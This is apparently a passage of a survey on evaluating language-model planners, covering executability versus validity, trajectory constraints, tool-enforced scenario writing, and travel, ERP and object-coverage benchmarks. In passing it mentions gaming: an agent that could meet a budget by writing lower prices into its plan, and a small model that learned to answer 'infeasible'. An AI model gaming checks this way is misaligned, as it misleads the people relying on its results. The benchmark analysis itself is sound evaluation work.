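Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn treat rising executability as progress, and it is partly that, because the model learned to respect rules it had not seen in training. But a model can also keep every rule by making safe moves that don't bring it closer to the goal. On new problems, the method whose plans were all executable solved none of them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, produced far fewer executable plans, but more than half of those reached the goal.

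The same gap appears in much stronger models. Armony and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Satellite, a set of problems about pointing spacecraft instruments and taking images. Each model produced valid plans 39% of the time, but their plans were executable 74%, 97% and 54% of the time. Someone trying to improve GPT 6 Sol and Gemini would need to know that GPT 6 Sol's failures were almost all plans that ran but missed the goal, while Gemini's were mostly plans that could not run.

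The kind of prompt also made a large difference. On Satellite, averaged over all eight models, prompts that told the model to track the state step by step gave 96% executable plans but only 17% valid ones. Prompts written in PDDL gave 65% executable plans and 57% valid ones, so choosing a prompt by executability would have meant choosing the one that solved fewer problems.

Armony and colleagues also measure how far a plan gets by dividing the number of actions before the first impossible one by the total number of actions in the plan. The three-action block plan scores 1/3. Across all their problems, 58.3% of invalid plans failed at the first action. They take this as a sign that the models do not keep track of the state. But the first action only has to fit the initial state, which is in the prompt, so it seems at least as likely that the models misread the starting facts.

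### Reaching the goal with a plan that fails

A plan can also reach the goal and then fail. If the corrected block plan had a fifth action, put-down(blue), that action would be impossible because the blue block would already be on the red one and the arm would be empty. VAL would reject the plan even though the blocks would be where the user wanted them.

In *OntoPlan*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) score whether a plan runs separately from whether it reaches the goal. Their 150 tasks ask a household robot to, for example, move a vase or cook a chicken in one of five simulated buildings. They run each plan until it ends or hits an impossible action, then check whether the goal is met in the resulting state. The "Goal Reached" score can be higher than the "Plan Executable" score because only the latter requires the whole plan to run. In the building called Lindenwood, an earlier system, DELTA,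 scored 0.17 for executability and 0.23 for goals reached. With 30 tasks per building, five plans ran in full and seven reached the goal, so at least two of those seven hit an impossible action after reaching it. Another system, SayPlan, scored 0.17 and 0.20 in a different building.

Nam and colleagues count a task as a success only if the plan runs in full and passes every other check. This seems right for a robot, since nobody can be sure what it will do when it attempts an impossible action. Reporting both numbers still helps, because a plan with one unnecessary step at the end is much easier to repair than one that fails at the start.

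### Rules about the whole course of a plan

Some instructions specify what must happen during a task. One of the OntoPlan tasks is to take a T-shirt from a bed, wash it and put it back. The T-shirt is on the bed both before and after, so a test of the final state would pass a robot that did nothing. Nam and colleagues therefore add a "sometime" condition, which requires that, at least once, the T-shirt is in the washer while the washer is on. A plan that switched the washer on and immediately off again would still pass, because the condition sets no minimum time.

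An "always" condition has to be true in the initial state and after every action. For example, if the user wants every door open except the one to the home office, the evaluator checks after each step that the office door is still closed. Otherwise a robot could open it, walk through and close it again without penalty. Six of the tasks also have an "ordering" condition, which requires one state to first occur no later than another.

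Many planners, including Fast Downward, cannot handle such rules directly. Nam and colleagues use Fast Downward, so they convert each "always" rule into an ordinary goal. They add a flag to the PDDL that any action breaking the rule will set, and they require the flag to be unset at the end. The flag stays set even if a later action reverses the violation.

Checking rules about actions requires a similar record. Huang, Mohan and colleagues add one such rule to the block problem: whenever the arm moves the red block, it must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. A single arrangement of the blocks doesn't show whether the plan follows this rule, so a checker has to inspect the list of actions or add a new fact, such as "red was the last block moved". The four-action plan breaks the rule. A correct plan has six actions because it picks up the yellow block and puts it down again after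 moving the red one.

Rules like this are hard for models as well as for checkers. Huang, Mohan and colleagues found that adding a one-sentence constraint roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models. On *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark that generates plain-language planning problems with rules about the whole sequence of states, performance fell consistently as the number of rules rose.

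### Enforcing the rules while the model writes

A checker that runs on a finished plan can only accept or reject it, but the same rules can instead limit what the model can write. Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026), in *Authoring for Living Worlds*, tried both approaches on scenarios for short films, which a game engine acts out with two to six characters. The engine has its own catalogue of actions, objects and places. A seated character must stand up before sitting again, and characters can only put down objects they have picked up.

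In their first system, GPT-5 wrote each scenario in six stages, from the concept to the detailed scenes, with the relevant rules in the prompt. GPT-5 had to repeat a stage if the output was in the wrong format, but the system did not check the scenario against the state of the simulated world. GPT-5 attempted 50 stories and completed 45 scenarios, none of which ran. In 21, a character broke a rule about states, for example by sitting down twice. Eight got the name of an action slightly wrong, such as "LookAtWatch" instead of "LookAtTheWatch", and five mishandled objects. The engine could not place any of the 45, because their scenes needed things that no available location had, such as a laptop in a living room.

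The second system used Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write a scenario only through more than 30 tools. The software behind the tools tracked each character's location and what they were holding, offered only the actions possible at that moment, and rejected anything else with an explanation. Of 25 scenarios, 20 ran to the end. The other five followed the rules but crashed or stalled in the engine.

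The two systems used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools. Cudlenco and colleagues argue that the model cannot explain the gap, because the winning system had the cheaper and weaker one. The model is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a cheaper model is not necessarily worse at a particular task. The stories also differed. The 25 came from descriptions of scenarios that the same engine had produced earlier, so each was known to have a version that could run. The errors are better evidence for the tools, which would have immediately blocked a misspelt action or a character sitting down when already seated. Running both models in both systems on the same stories would isolate the effect of the tools.

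OntoPlan compares two setups that both use GPT-4o. In the full system, GPT-4o states the goals and the Fast Downward planner finds the actions. This system succeeded on 89% of tasks, compared with 31% when GPT-4o wrote the actions itself in a single attempt. The second setup removed both the planner and the chance to revise after a failure, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

Once tools enforce the rules, checking that a plan runs mostly tests the tools and the engine, not the model's own understanding of the rules. Cudlenco and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the events in the 20 films that ran matched those in the original scenarios. The average match was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a randomly chosen scenario with the same type of scene and number of characters.

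### From 12% to near-perfect scores

Early results on formal planning were poor. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reported that on average only about 12% of the plans written by GPT-4, then the best model, could run without error and reach the goal. GPT-4 solved about 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, and Claude 3 Opus reached 59.3% in one setting. But no model exceeded 4.3% on Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects. The renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were recalling plans rather than working them out.

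Newer models can do well even when the problems are disguised. La Malfa and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, and it scored between 96.8% and 99.2% without help. GPT-5.4 scored 7.3% to 49.3% alone, but 90% to 100% when it wrote PDDL for a planner and other model-based agents corrected its mistakes.

These percentages are only approximate. La Malfa and colleagues scored the plans with GPT-5-mini instead of VAL, asking it to judge whether each plan, written out in ordinary language, matched the correct one. When they repeated the judging three times on GPT-5.4's unaided plans, the success rates for the PlanBench sets varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5.4's low scores are also odd, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% unaided on the same sets. The settings or the judge may partly explain this.

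Corrêa and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they validated every plan with VAL. They generated 360 new problems, covering eight kinds from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and gave each model the PDDL files, two worked examples and a list of common mistakes. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

| Model or planner | Problems solved out of 360 | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
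|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition-winning planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (competition-winning planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (widely used planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows it recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names, so memory may have helped it there. On the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems than before.

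The length of the plans also undermines an older argument. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn pointed out that a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 36.6% chance of getting 100 steps right in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. By the same calculation, even a 50% chance of doing that would require about 99.96% accuracy per step. Either these models are extremely accurate on repetitive problems, or they correct their errors before answering, which the calculation does not account for.

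Armony and colleagues' much weaker results come partly from different conditions. Four of their eight models were small open-weight models, and most of their prompts were in plain language. On Satellite, 3% of plans were valid when the prompt was in plain language without an example, compared with 57% when it was in PDDL with an example. It is therefore too early to conclude that a model that plans well from PDDL will plan equally well from a plain-language request.

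### What a nearly perfect pass rate leaves open

When almost every plan passes, the check can no longer rank the best models, but it is still worth running because it takes little compute and a plan that fails is certainly unusable under the stated rules. Harder problems can also make the check useful for ranking again. The usual PlanBench Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, while Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of their 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the planner LAMA solved 34.

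A high pass rate also helps locate the remaining errors. In OntoPlan, all 149 plans the system returned could run, but about 16 failed the task, mostly because the system chose the wrong object or place. On ten deliberately vague requests, such as one for "the book I was reading yesterday", the system had to guess. It returned eight plans, all of which ran, but only one reached the goal. When a person answered its questions, it returned ten plans, and eight reached the goal.

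A valid plan can be needlessly long, like the three-trip plan for the van. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by taking every tower apart and rebuilding from the table, and VAL accepts such plans.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured this waste in Gemini 3 Pro. They designed block problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

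C = Σ 2·d(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here n is the number of blocks that belong in the goal tower, and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. Every block in the way requires two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each goal block except the lowest then takes two more. If the goal is to put one block on another, and those two blocks start with seven and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

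When each tower contained at most one goal block, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems, but only 21% with the shortest possible plan. Its valid plans stayed close to the minimum length, even with more than 100 goal blocks. When two goal blocks shared a tower, it still solved about 58%, so a benchmark that reported only validity would have shown no change. But it found the shortest plan for only 10% of these problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than the minimum.

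The formula is useful because the shortest plan is often hard to find. Bohnet and colleagues also ran a planner that guarantees optimal plans, and it solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit. A benchmark without a formula can compare each plan with the shortest one found so far by any planner or model, although a shorter one may exist.

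## Checking explicit constraints one by one

A block puzzle comes with its rules, but someone planning a holiday only describes what they want, so a travel benchmark has to turn that description into separate tests.

### From a request to a set of tests

Suppose a couple asks an agent to plan three days in Rome, flying from Paris with their dog. They want one hotel room, a hire car and a visit to a particular museum, for at most $800 excluding meals. They would also like to eat local food if possible. The agent returns a plan that costs $775. The flight lands at 11:00, and the visit to the museum, which is 30 km from the airport, starts at 11:30.

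| Requirement | Test | Value in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Flights + hotel + car + tickets ≤ $800 | 360 + 240 + 135 + 40 = $775 | true |
| Dates | Each of the three days has an entry, and both nights have a hotel | 3 days, 2 nights | true |
| Existing hotel | The database has a hotel of that name in Rome | One match | true |
| Existing flights | Flight numbers, cities and times match the database | Both match | true |
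| Opening hours | The museum is open for the whole visit | Visit 11:30–13:00, open 9:00–18:00 | true |
| Reachable connections | The gap between two events is at least the minimum travel time | 30 minutes available, 45 needed | false |

The plan passes five of the six tests. It fails the sixth because the couple would arrive late at the museum, which nobody could tell from the total cost.

The last test needs a rule for how long a journey takes. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, set the minimum time in minutes for a journey of d kilometres as follows:

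t(d) = min( max(45, 15 + d), 180 + 60d/700 )

The first part of the rule covers travel by land at 60 km/h, with 15 minutes added and a minimum total of 45 minutes. The second part covers flying at 700 km/h, with three hours added for airports. The rule uses whichever is faster, which is land travel up to about 180 km. For 30 km, it gives 45 minutes.

Even simple tests involve decisions that affect the results, such as where prices come from and how much tolerance to allow. A checker should look up prices itself, because an agent could otherwise meet any budget by writing lower prices into the plan. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample budget test for a $2,000 limit that accepts any total up to 1.5 times the limit, so a $2,900 trip would pass. In TREK, any plan that exceeds the budget fails, but a visit only has to last for the attraction's minimum duration or 60 minutes,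 whichever is shorter. Qi and colleagues added the 60-minute cap because the full minimum durations would have failed 26% of the timed visits in their reference solutions. One hour at a theme park therefore passes, although their guidelines recommend three to eight hours.

### Hard constraints, commonsense constraints and preferences

Travel benchmarks usually sort requirements into three groups. Hard constraints are requirements the user states and the plan must meet, such as the $800 limit. Commonsense constraints are equally necessary, but the user doesn't state them. Examples are having a hotel every night and enough time to travel between places. A feasible plan must satisfy both groups. Preferences, such as the couple's wish for local food, make some feasible plans better than others.

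Benchmarks differ in what they count as a hard constraint. Xu and colleagues, for instance, include a consistent order of events. The label matters less than whether a plan fails if it breaks the rule.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score preferences. Xu and colleagues report preferences as a separate rate. *ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a plan to meet at least 75% of them. *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences to rank plans that are already safe. Its household robots have to avoid spreading contamination, and each user ranks ten kinds of cost by importance. A robot with a dirty gripper pad can wash it or replace it, and the better choice depends on whether the user would rather save water or spare parts. Handling food with a dirty pad is unacceptable whatever the user's priorities.

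TravelPlanner, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential early benchmark of this kind. For each of its 1,225 requests, an agent searches six travel databases and then writes a multi-day itinerary. The itinerary passes only if it is in the right format and satisfies every commonsense and hard constraint. According to Qi and colleagues, an agent using GPT-4-Turbo passed only 0.6% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo also converted the itineraries from free text into a structured form before a program checked them, so some failures may have been conversion errors.

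Checking constraints separately can show that fixing one fault has caused others. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) used TravelPlanner to test a program that repeatedly revised GPT-4o's itineraries to reduce their cost. The share of itineraries that met every hard constraint rose from 50% to 60%, but the share of individual commonsense constraints satisfied fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. The share of itineraries with no commonsense errors stayed at 35%, so most of the new errors were probably in itineraries that already had at least one.

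### TREK's nine tests

TREK has 800 travel requests, of which 533 have a solution and 267 do not. Qi and colleagues built an artificial database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars in 375 cities. An agent can make up to 15 searches before submitting either a day-by-day itinerary or a refusal. A program marks the submission by fixed rules, without using a language model. Every task has a reference solution that earns full marks.

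Qi and colleagues ran 15 models in the same agent software. For four of these models, the table shows the percentage of applicable tasks on which the model failed each test.

| Test | Requirement | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nova-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested items | The plan includes everything requested and covers the whole trip | 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 78.2 |
| Existence | Every flight, hotel, attraction and car is in the database | 5.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 27.8 |
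| Implied needs | Bookings suit the type of traveller | 53.7 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 89.6 |
| Destination, one city | The plan goes to the right city | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Destinations, several cities | The plan includes every city | 9.6 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 37.9 |
| Budget | The total is within the limit | 5.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 27.0 |
| Solvability | The agent correctly judges whether the task is possible | 4.4 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
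| Opening hours | Visits fit the opening hours and last long enough | 5.4 | 16.9 | 10.1 | 59.5 |
| Travel time | Each journey fits the time available | 13.3 | 50.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |

GPT-5.6 was the strongest agent, and its plans passed every applicable test on 46.2% of the solvable tasks. Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%. The median agent scored 6.6%, and Nova-Pro never produced a fully feasible plan. The ranking leaves out Claude models, which were unavailable in the region where Qi and colleagues ran the tests.

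The weakest agents failed at almost everything. Nova-Pro usually omitted something the traveller had asked for or left part of the trip unplanned. GPT-5.6 met all the implied needs on only 46.3% of the tasks that had any, though it passed each of the other eight tests at least 86.7% of the time.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had a more specific problem. It was close to GPT-5.6 on most tests but left too little time for travel on 85.4% of tasks, and it solved only 4.9% of the solvable tasks. Its developers could learn much more from the results of the individual tests than from the solve rate.

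Agents had a free tool that gave the exact minimum time for any journey. Qwen3-Next-80B used it on 95.6% of tasks and still failed the travel-time test on 93.8%. Qi and colleagues conclude that the agents were poor at scheduling, since they could look up the minimum times. That is plausible, but the 95.6% includes every task on which the agent used the tool at least once, so it may have looked up one journey and guessed the rest.

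### Scoring needs that the traveller implies

TREK has 13 types of traveller, such as "with pets" and "elderly travelers". The agent reads the type in the request and has to work out which facilities that person needs. Its instructions include a warning that the score depends on this. For each type, Qi and colleagues wrote fixed lists of suitable facilities for hotels, attractions and cars.

The checker examines each combination of traveller type, kind of booking and city. A combination scores 1 if the booking has at least one facility on the relevant list, and 0 otherwise. The task's score is the average of these, and the plan passes only if the average is 1. If the couple's hotel has pet beds and their car has pet seat belts, but the museum has nothing for pets, their plan scores 2/3 and fails. They could fix it by adding a second attraction with a pet rest area, because the checker counts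 only the best match for each kind of booking.

This method gives the same result every time, but the result is sometimes wrong. The hotel list for travellers with pets includes "durable flooring", so a hotel with such floors would pass even if it did not admit dogs. The list for disabled travellers includes both ramps and Braille signs, so a hotel with Braille signs but no ramp would pass for a wheelchair user. TREK has no such list for flights, so the couple's plan could pass even if the airline refused to carry their dog. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the lists for ease of checking and that no survey supports the exact contents.

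GPT-5.6's failure rate of 53.7% may also make it seem less accurate than it is. A task with two types of traveller, three kinds of booking and two cities can have 12 combinations. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, would get all 12 right only 54% of the time.

Qi and colleagues checked whether near misses explained the low scores. They lowered the pass mark on every test from 1.0 to 0.95, and no agent passed more than one additional task. But a plan that misses one of 12 combinations scores only 0.92, so most plans with a single unsuitable booking would still fail.

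### Why a correct refusal earns credit

People sometimes ask for the impossible. If a benchmark contains only solvable tasks, an agent loses nothing by never refusing, even if it invents a hotel or ignores the budget when it gets stuck. In TREK, 89 requests name something not in the database, 89 require a flight that does not exist, and 89 have a budget below the lowest possible cost. The agent has to refuse and give the right reason, which the checker works out independently from the database.

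GPT-5.6 did this on 97.0% of the impossible tasks, Nova-Pro on 59.9%, and Qwen3-Next-80B on 23.2%. In a combined score for all 800 tasks, Nova-Pro would get about 20% even though it never produced a fully feasible plan, and GPT-5.6 would rise from 46.2% to about 63%. Qi and colleagues therefore report solvable and impossible tasks separately. The small model in BANGLAPLAN that learned to answer "infeasible" also shows why this is necessary.

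Whether a task is impossible depends on the rules of the benchmark. One TREK request is for a three-day round trip from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France on a budget of $8,400. The correct response is to refuse, because the database has no direct flight and the agent's instructions forbid connections. A human travel agent would look for a connecting route.

Authors can also wrongly label a possible task as impossible. An earlier version of TREK treated 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, including luxury travellers with pets. Qi and colleagues audited the database and found that each pair had more than 2,000 hotels, attractions or cars that suited both types. Some of the exclusions also reflected stereotypes, such as the assumption that disabled travellers do not want nightlife. Qi and colleagues now exclude only combinations they consider contradictory, such as a solo traveller in a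 party of four.

### Broken rules and poor trade-offs

An agent can fail a planning task by breaking a rule or by choosing a plan that follows every rule but costs more than necessary. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, which measures both kinds of failure. Its 300 tasks take place in Odoo, software that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and production. Rana and Ivanov generated the tasks and their checks from formal specifications, and used a solver to find the best possible result for each task that has something to optimise. Each task has 84 checks on average.

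In one of the easier tasks, the agent has to supply 32 office panels to four customers within six to eight days. The warehouse has 27, so the agent has to buy at least five. The panels sell for $442.85 each, and the business requires a profit margin of at least 28.7% on the panels it buys. Four offers are available.

| Offer | Smallest order that covers the shortage | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
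| $380.63 each, 3 days, minimum 3 | 5 | $1,903.15 | Fails: margin is about 14% |
| $253.30 each, 12 days, minimum 9 | 9 | $2,279.70 | Fails: arrives too late |
| $143.53 each, 18 days, minimum 18 | 18 | $2,583.54 | Fails: arrives too late |
| $278.72 each, 6 days, minimum 11 | 11 | $3,065.92 | Passes |

Only one of these orders meets the rules, and it is the most expensive, so a benchmark that compared only final costs would rank it last.

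Rana and Ivanov tested five models, which operated Odoo by writing code, using a web browser or controlling a mouse and keyboard. They began 16,159 trials but stopped two of the 12 combinations of model and interface early because the models kept scoring zero. The headline rates cover the 15,000 trials from the other ten combinations.

Agents met every hard constraint in 25.9% of these trials and earned full marks in 17.4%. Full marks require both reaching the certified optimum and linking related records correctly, so slightly more than 17.4% of trials may have reached the optimum.

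Among trials with no broken constraint, Rana and Ivanov report a mean optimality score of 93.4 out of 100. (Their figures for the ten combinations average about 92, which makes little practical difference.) When the aim is to minimise spending, the score for a plan that costs a, when the minimum is e, is

100 × exp(−5(a − e)/e)

ignoring a small tolerance for rounding. A score of 93.4 therefore corresponds to spending only about 1.4% more than necessary.

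These results suggest that the agents' main problem was breaking constraints. They broke at least one in about 70% of trials, and another 4% of trials left no readable result. They met every constraint but scored below full marks in only 8.5% of trials.

On harder tasks, agents mainly broke more constraints. Across all 16,159 trials, the share with no broken constraint fell from 41.5% on easy tasks to 11.4% on hard ones. Among trials that broke no constraint, the share with full marks fell from 83% to 58%. The agents' trade-offs also got worse, but this explains less of the overall decline.

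The optimality score is high partly because it covers only trials with no broken constraint, which were more often on easy tasks. In addition, 24 of the 300 tasks have nothing to optimise, so any feasible plan for them scores 100. On the tasks where the agents broke constraints, they might have made poor trade-offs if they had met them.

Agents broke different kinds of rules depending on whether they operated the software through code or a browser. When agents wrote code, 68.9% of failed trials broke a timing rule, but only 13.1% had an error in the customers' orders. In one of these trials, GLM-5.1 scheduled production to begin before the parts could arrive. When agents used the browser, 66.0% of failed trials had an error in the customers' orders, often because the agent had left a field blank or not confirmed a form. These are failures to operate the software and don't show that the agent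 misunderstood the rule. In another browser trial, GPT-5.5 noted that a supplier would deliver too late and then ordered from it anyway.

Other kinds of task can produce the opposite pattern. In ConstraintBench's facility-location problems, most plans were feasible but none was optimal. Chen and colleagues also score feasibility and optimality separately for household robots. Their solver-based planner safely completed or correctly rejected 94.4% of tasks. When it also had to find the lowest cost under the user's priorities, it succeeded on 90.4%.

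### What constraint tests leave out

A checker can test only the constraints that someone has written down. Rana and Ivanov point out that the instruction, the reference solution and the checker can be perfectly consistent and still all omit the same business rule. Human reviewers can find some of these gaps. Fifteen people rated TREK's reference itineraries an average of 4.25 out of 5 for realism and whether a traveller could follow them. They did not rate the agents' plans, so it is unknown how often a traveller would be happy with a plan that passes every test.

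Artificial data makes exact checking possible because its creators can ensure that every price, timetable and location is consistent. But the checker may reject things that exist in the real world. When Nova-Pro planned a visit to the Hagia Sophia in Istanbul, its plan failed the existence test because TREK's database does not contain the building. The agent had broken an explicit instruction to use only the database, but a tourist could have followed that part of the plan.

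Xu and colleagues built VeriTrip from real information instead. They saved 8,210 documents from travel sites and other sources, including outdated and contradictory ones, and agents have to find the facts in them. The checker uses a hidden table of facts that a language model extracted and people compared with the documents. This is more realistic but takes more work, and VeriTrip has only 228 requests. The saved pages also don't show whether a hotel has since sold out.

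Both TREK and ERP-Bench give agents clearer instructions than most people would. TREK's instructions explain the rules on travel time and opening hours, and its requests name the type of traveller. Someone planning a real trip might mention only that their grandmother struggles with stairs, and the agent would have to work out that she needs a lift or a ground-floor room. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests at work. The same agents would probably do worse on less explicit requests.

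## Checking that every required object is present

An empty plan meets a van's load limit, and many other constraints, because it contains nothing that could break them. If a company limits the hotel for a two-night trip to $150 a night and the agent books no hotel, a checker finds no booking over the limit. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true, because a statement about every member of a group holds when the group is empty.

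The checker also needs a rule based on the request, that each of the two nights must have a hotel. It then checks both nights even if the agent booked nothing, so it fails the empty plan.

Leaving out one required object can remove many checks at once. *VIGOR* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asks language models to write programs that arrange eleven pieces of equipment in a factory workspace. Two of the pieces sit on others, which leaves nine separate groups and 36 pairs of groups. Each layout gets 94 geometric checks: 11 for distance from the edge of the workspace, 11 for keeping the main aisle free, and two for each pair of groups, one for collisions and one for spacing. If the checker tested only the equipment it found, leaving out one free-standing machine would remove 18 of the 94 checks and give the other machines more room. *VIGOR* requires all eleven pieces and counts all 94 checks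 as violated if a response produces no valid scene.

### Object coverage and surplus objects

Object coverage measures omissions directly:

object coverage = required objects present ÷ required objects

Suppose a school gives a model a list of ten items to order from a supplier's catalogue. The model orders eight of them, leaves out the other two, and adds a tent that the supplier does not sell.

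| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object coverage | 8 required items present ÷ 10 required | 80% |
| Precision | 8 required items present ÷ 9 lines in the order | 89% |
| Surplus share | 1 line not required ÷ 9 lines in the order | 11% |
| Simple count | 9 lines in the order ÷ 10 required | 90% |

The simple count is misleading because it includes the invented tent, which offsets one of the missing items. If the model had invented two items, the order would have had ten lines but still covered only 80% of the list.

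Coverage is the share of required items that were ordered, while precision is the share of ordered items that were required. Neither is enough alone, because an order for the whole catalogue has 100% coverage and an order for a single correct item has 100% precision. Precision is undefined for an empty order, since the calculation divides zero by zero, so the benchmark's designers have to decide in advance what score it gets.

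An invented object, such as the tent, does not exist in the catalogue or database, and including it is almost always an error. Other surplus objects exist but nobody asked for them, and whether they matter depends on the task. The school would have to pay for an extra sleeping bag, but someone who asks for a picture of a living room may be happy with an extra lamp.

### What papers call it

Papers use several names for measures like object coverage, and the names do not always mean the same thing. (Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is unrelated.)

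*PIP-LLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports "goal condition recall" for teams of simulated household robots. One command is to slice the lettuce, throw away the mug and switch off the light. If the robots do the first two but leave the light on, they achieve two of the three conditions. The measure therefore covers what has happened to the objects, not just whether they are present. The reported figures are evidently the share of conditions achieved, since Shi and colleagues treat higher values as better, although their written definition reads like the share missed.

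The share of goal conditions achieved can reveal partial completion, which executability and success rates do not show. On 25 vaguely worded tasks, 67% of the actions planned by SMART-LLM, an earlier system, could run, but it achieved only 12% of the goal conditions and completed no task. On 41 clearer tasks, it achieved 82% of the conditions and completed 71% of the tasks, which means many of its failures there were partial.

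Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this measure "object fulfillment rate" in *Interleaved LLM and Motion Planning for Generalized Multi-Object Collection*. They give no formula, but their results show a tick or a cross for each of the nine objects that a robot had to collect. Their system, Inter-LLM, collected four of the nine, while a rival system, MoMa-LLM, collected at least six.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless rank Inter-LLM first, on an overall cost that adds up travel time, distance, collisions, failed grasps and a penalty of 100 for an object not collected. A lower cost is better. For the sixth object, MoMa-LLM succeeded after 183 seconds and several collisions, with a cost of about 390 by this formula. Inter-LLM failed to collect the object but got the better score, about 283. Yang and colleagues also report coverage separately, which at least lets a reader see this.

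"Completeness" means different things in two papers. In *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans a trip for a group of simulated travellers, and "preference completeness" is the share of their preferences that the agent correctly recorded during the conversation. An agent could record every preference and then ignore them all in the itinerary. In *ScIntBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model marks pictures of a computer-generated room from 0 to 10 for completeness. The marking instructions favour shelves with several objects on them and tables with small items, whether or not the description mentioned any, so surplus objects can raise the score as well as required ones.

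### Writing coverage as rules

A benchmark can also check coverage with pass-or-fail rules. GroupTravelBench has 650 tasks for groups of two to six people, and an itinerary is valid only if it passes nine checks.

| Check | Requirement | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Travel between cities | Every required journey has a feasible flight or train | The requested trip |
| Hotels | Every night has a hotel, and no night has two | The requested trip |
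| Journey times | Departures and arrivals are in a possible order | The contents of the plan |
| Overlaps | Nobody is in two places at once | The contents of the plan |
| Opening hours | Each place is open during the visit | The contents of the plan |
| Local transport | A feasible journey connects each activity to the next | The contents of the plan |
| Order of events | Each day's events are in time order | The contents of the plan |
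| Costs | Every item has a cost that matches the search results | The contents of the plan |
| Participants | Every person named belongs to the group | The contents of the plan |

The hotel check catches both missing and extra hotels. An average would be more lenient. A seven-day trip has six nights, so a plan with hotels for five of them would have 83% coverage, even though the travellers would have nowhere to sleep on the sixth.

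The local transport check also detects missing items, but the number of journeys it requires depends on how many activities the agent included. An itinerary with trains and hotels but no activities could be valid under these nine rules.

Cheng and colleagues address that gap with a separate utility score. A plan gets two points for including something a traveller insisted on and one point for something they would like. It loses one or two points for including something they dislike, but gets nothing for leaving it out. If leaving out dislikes added points, an empty itinerary would get all of those points.

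The best of the nine models tested, Qwen3.5-Plus, produced valid plans only 12% of the time, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1% for GPT-5.1. The most common error in the four models examined was a missing local journey. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this error about 42,000 times in 1,950 runs, or roughly 22 times per run, so it seems to have left out local journeys routinely.

How much the missing journeys matter depends on who uses the plan. Most tourists can get from a museum to a restaurant without written instructions, so for them the validity rate understates how useful the plans are. A program that books every taxi in advance would need every journey to be listed.

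### Missing objects in generated rooms

Developers train household robots in simulated rooms, and language models can help generate these rooms from written descriptions. *Apples on the Table?* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows a generated room that has no door and only one of the two apples in the description. A robot that has to carry both apples out of that room will fail however good it is, and its developers may blame the robot.

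The example also shows why quantities matter. If a checker counts kinds of object, the room has apples but no door, and coverage is 1/2. If it counts individual objects, one of three is present, and coverage is 1/3. For requests with quantities, the formula becomes

object coverage = Σ min(rₖ, pₖ) ÷ Σ rₖ

where rₖ is the number of objects of kind k that the task requires and pₖ is the number present. Taking the smaller of the two stops five apples from making up for a missing door.

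Kang and colleagues wrote 130 room descriptions and identified 1,250 constraints in them. The constraints cover floor layout (rooms, walls, doors and windows), material selection (the look of floors and walls), object selection (which objects are there and what they look like) and object placement (their position and direction). Their checker, LEGO-Eval, uses a language model that can read images. For each constraint, the model chooses from 21 tools that retrieve pictures or stored data about the room, then decides whether the room meets the constraint. Kang and colleagues used LEGO-Eval to compare five methods of generating rooms.

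| Method | Object selection | Object placement | Materials | Floor layout | All constraints | Rooms meeting every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutVLM | 49.8% | 46.0% | 65.3% | 95.6% | 60.6% | 10.0% |
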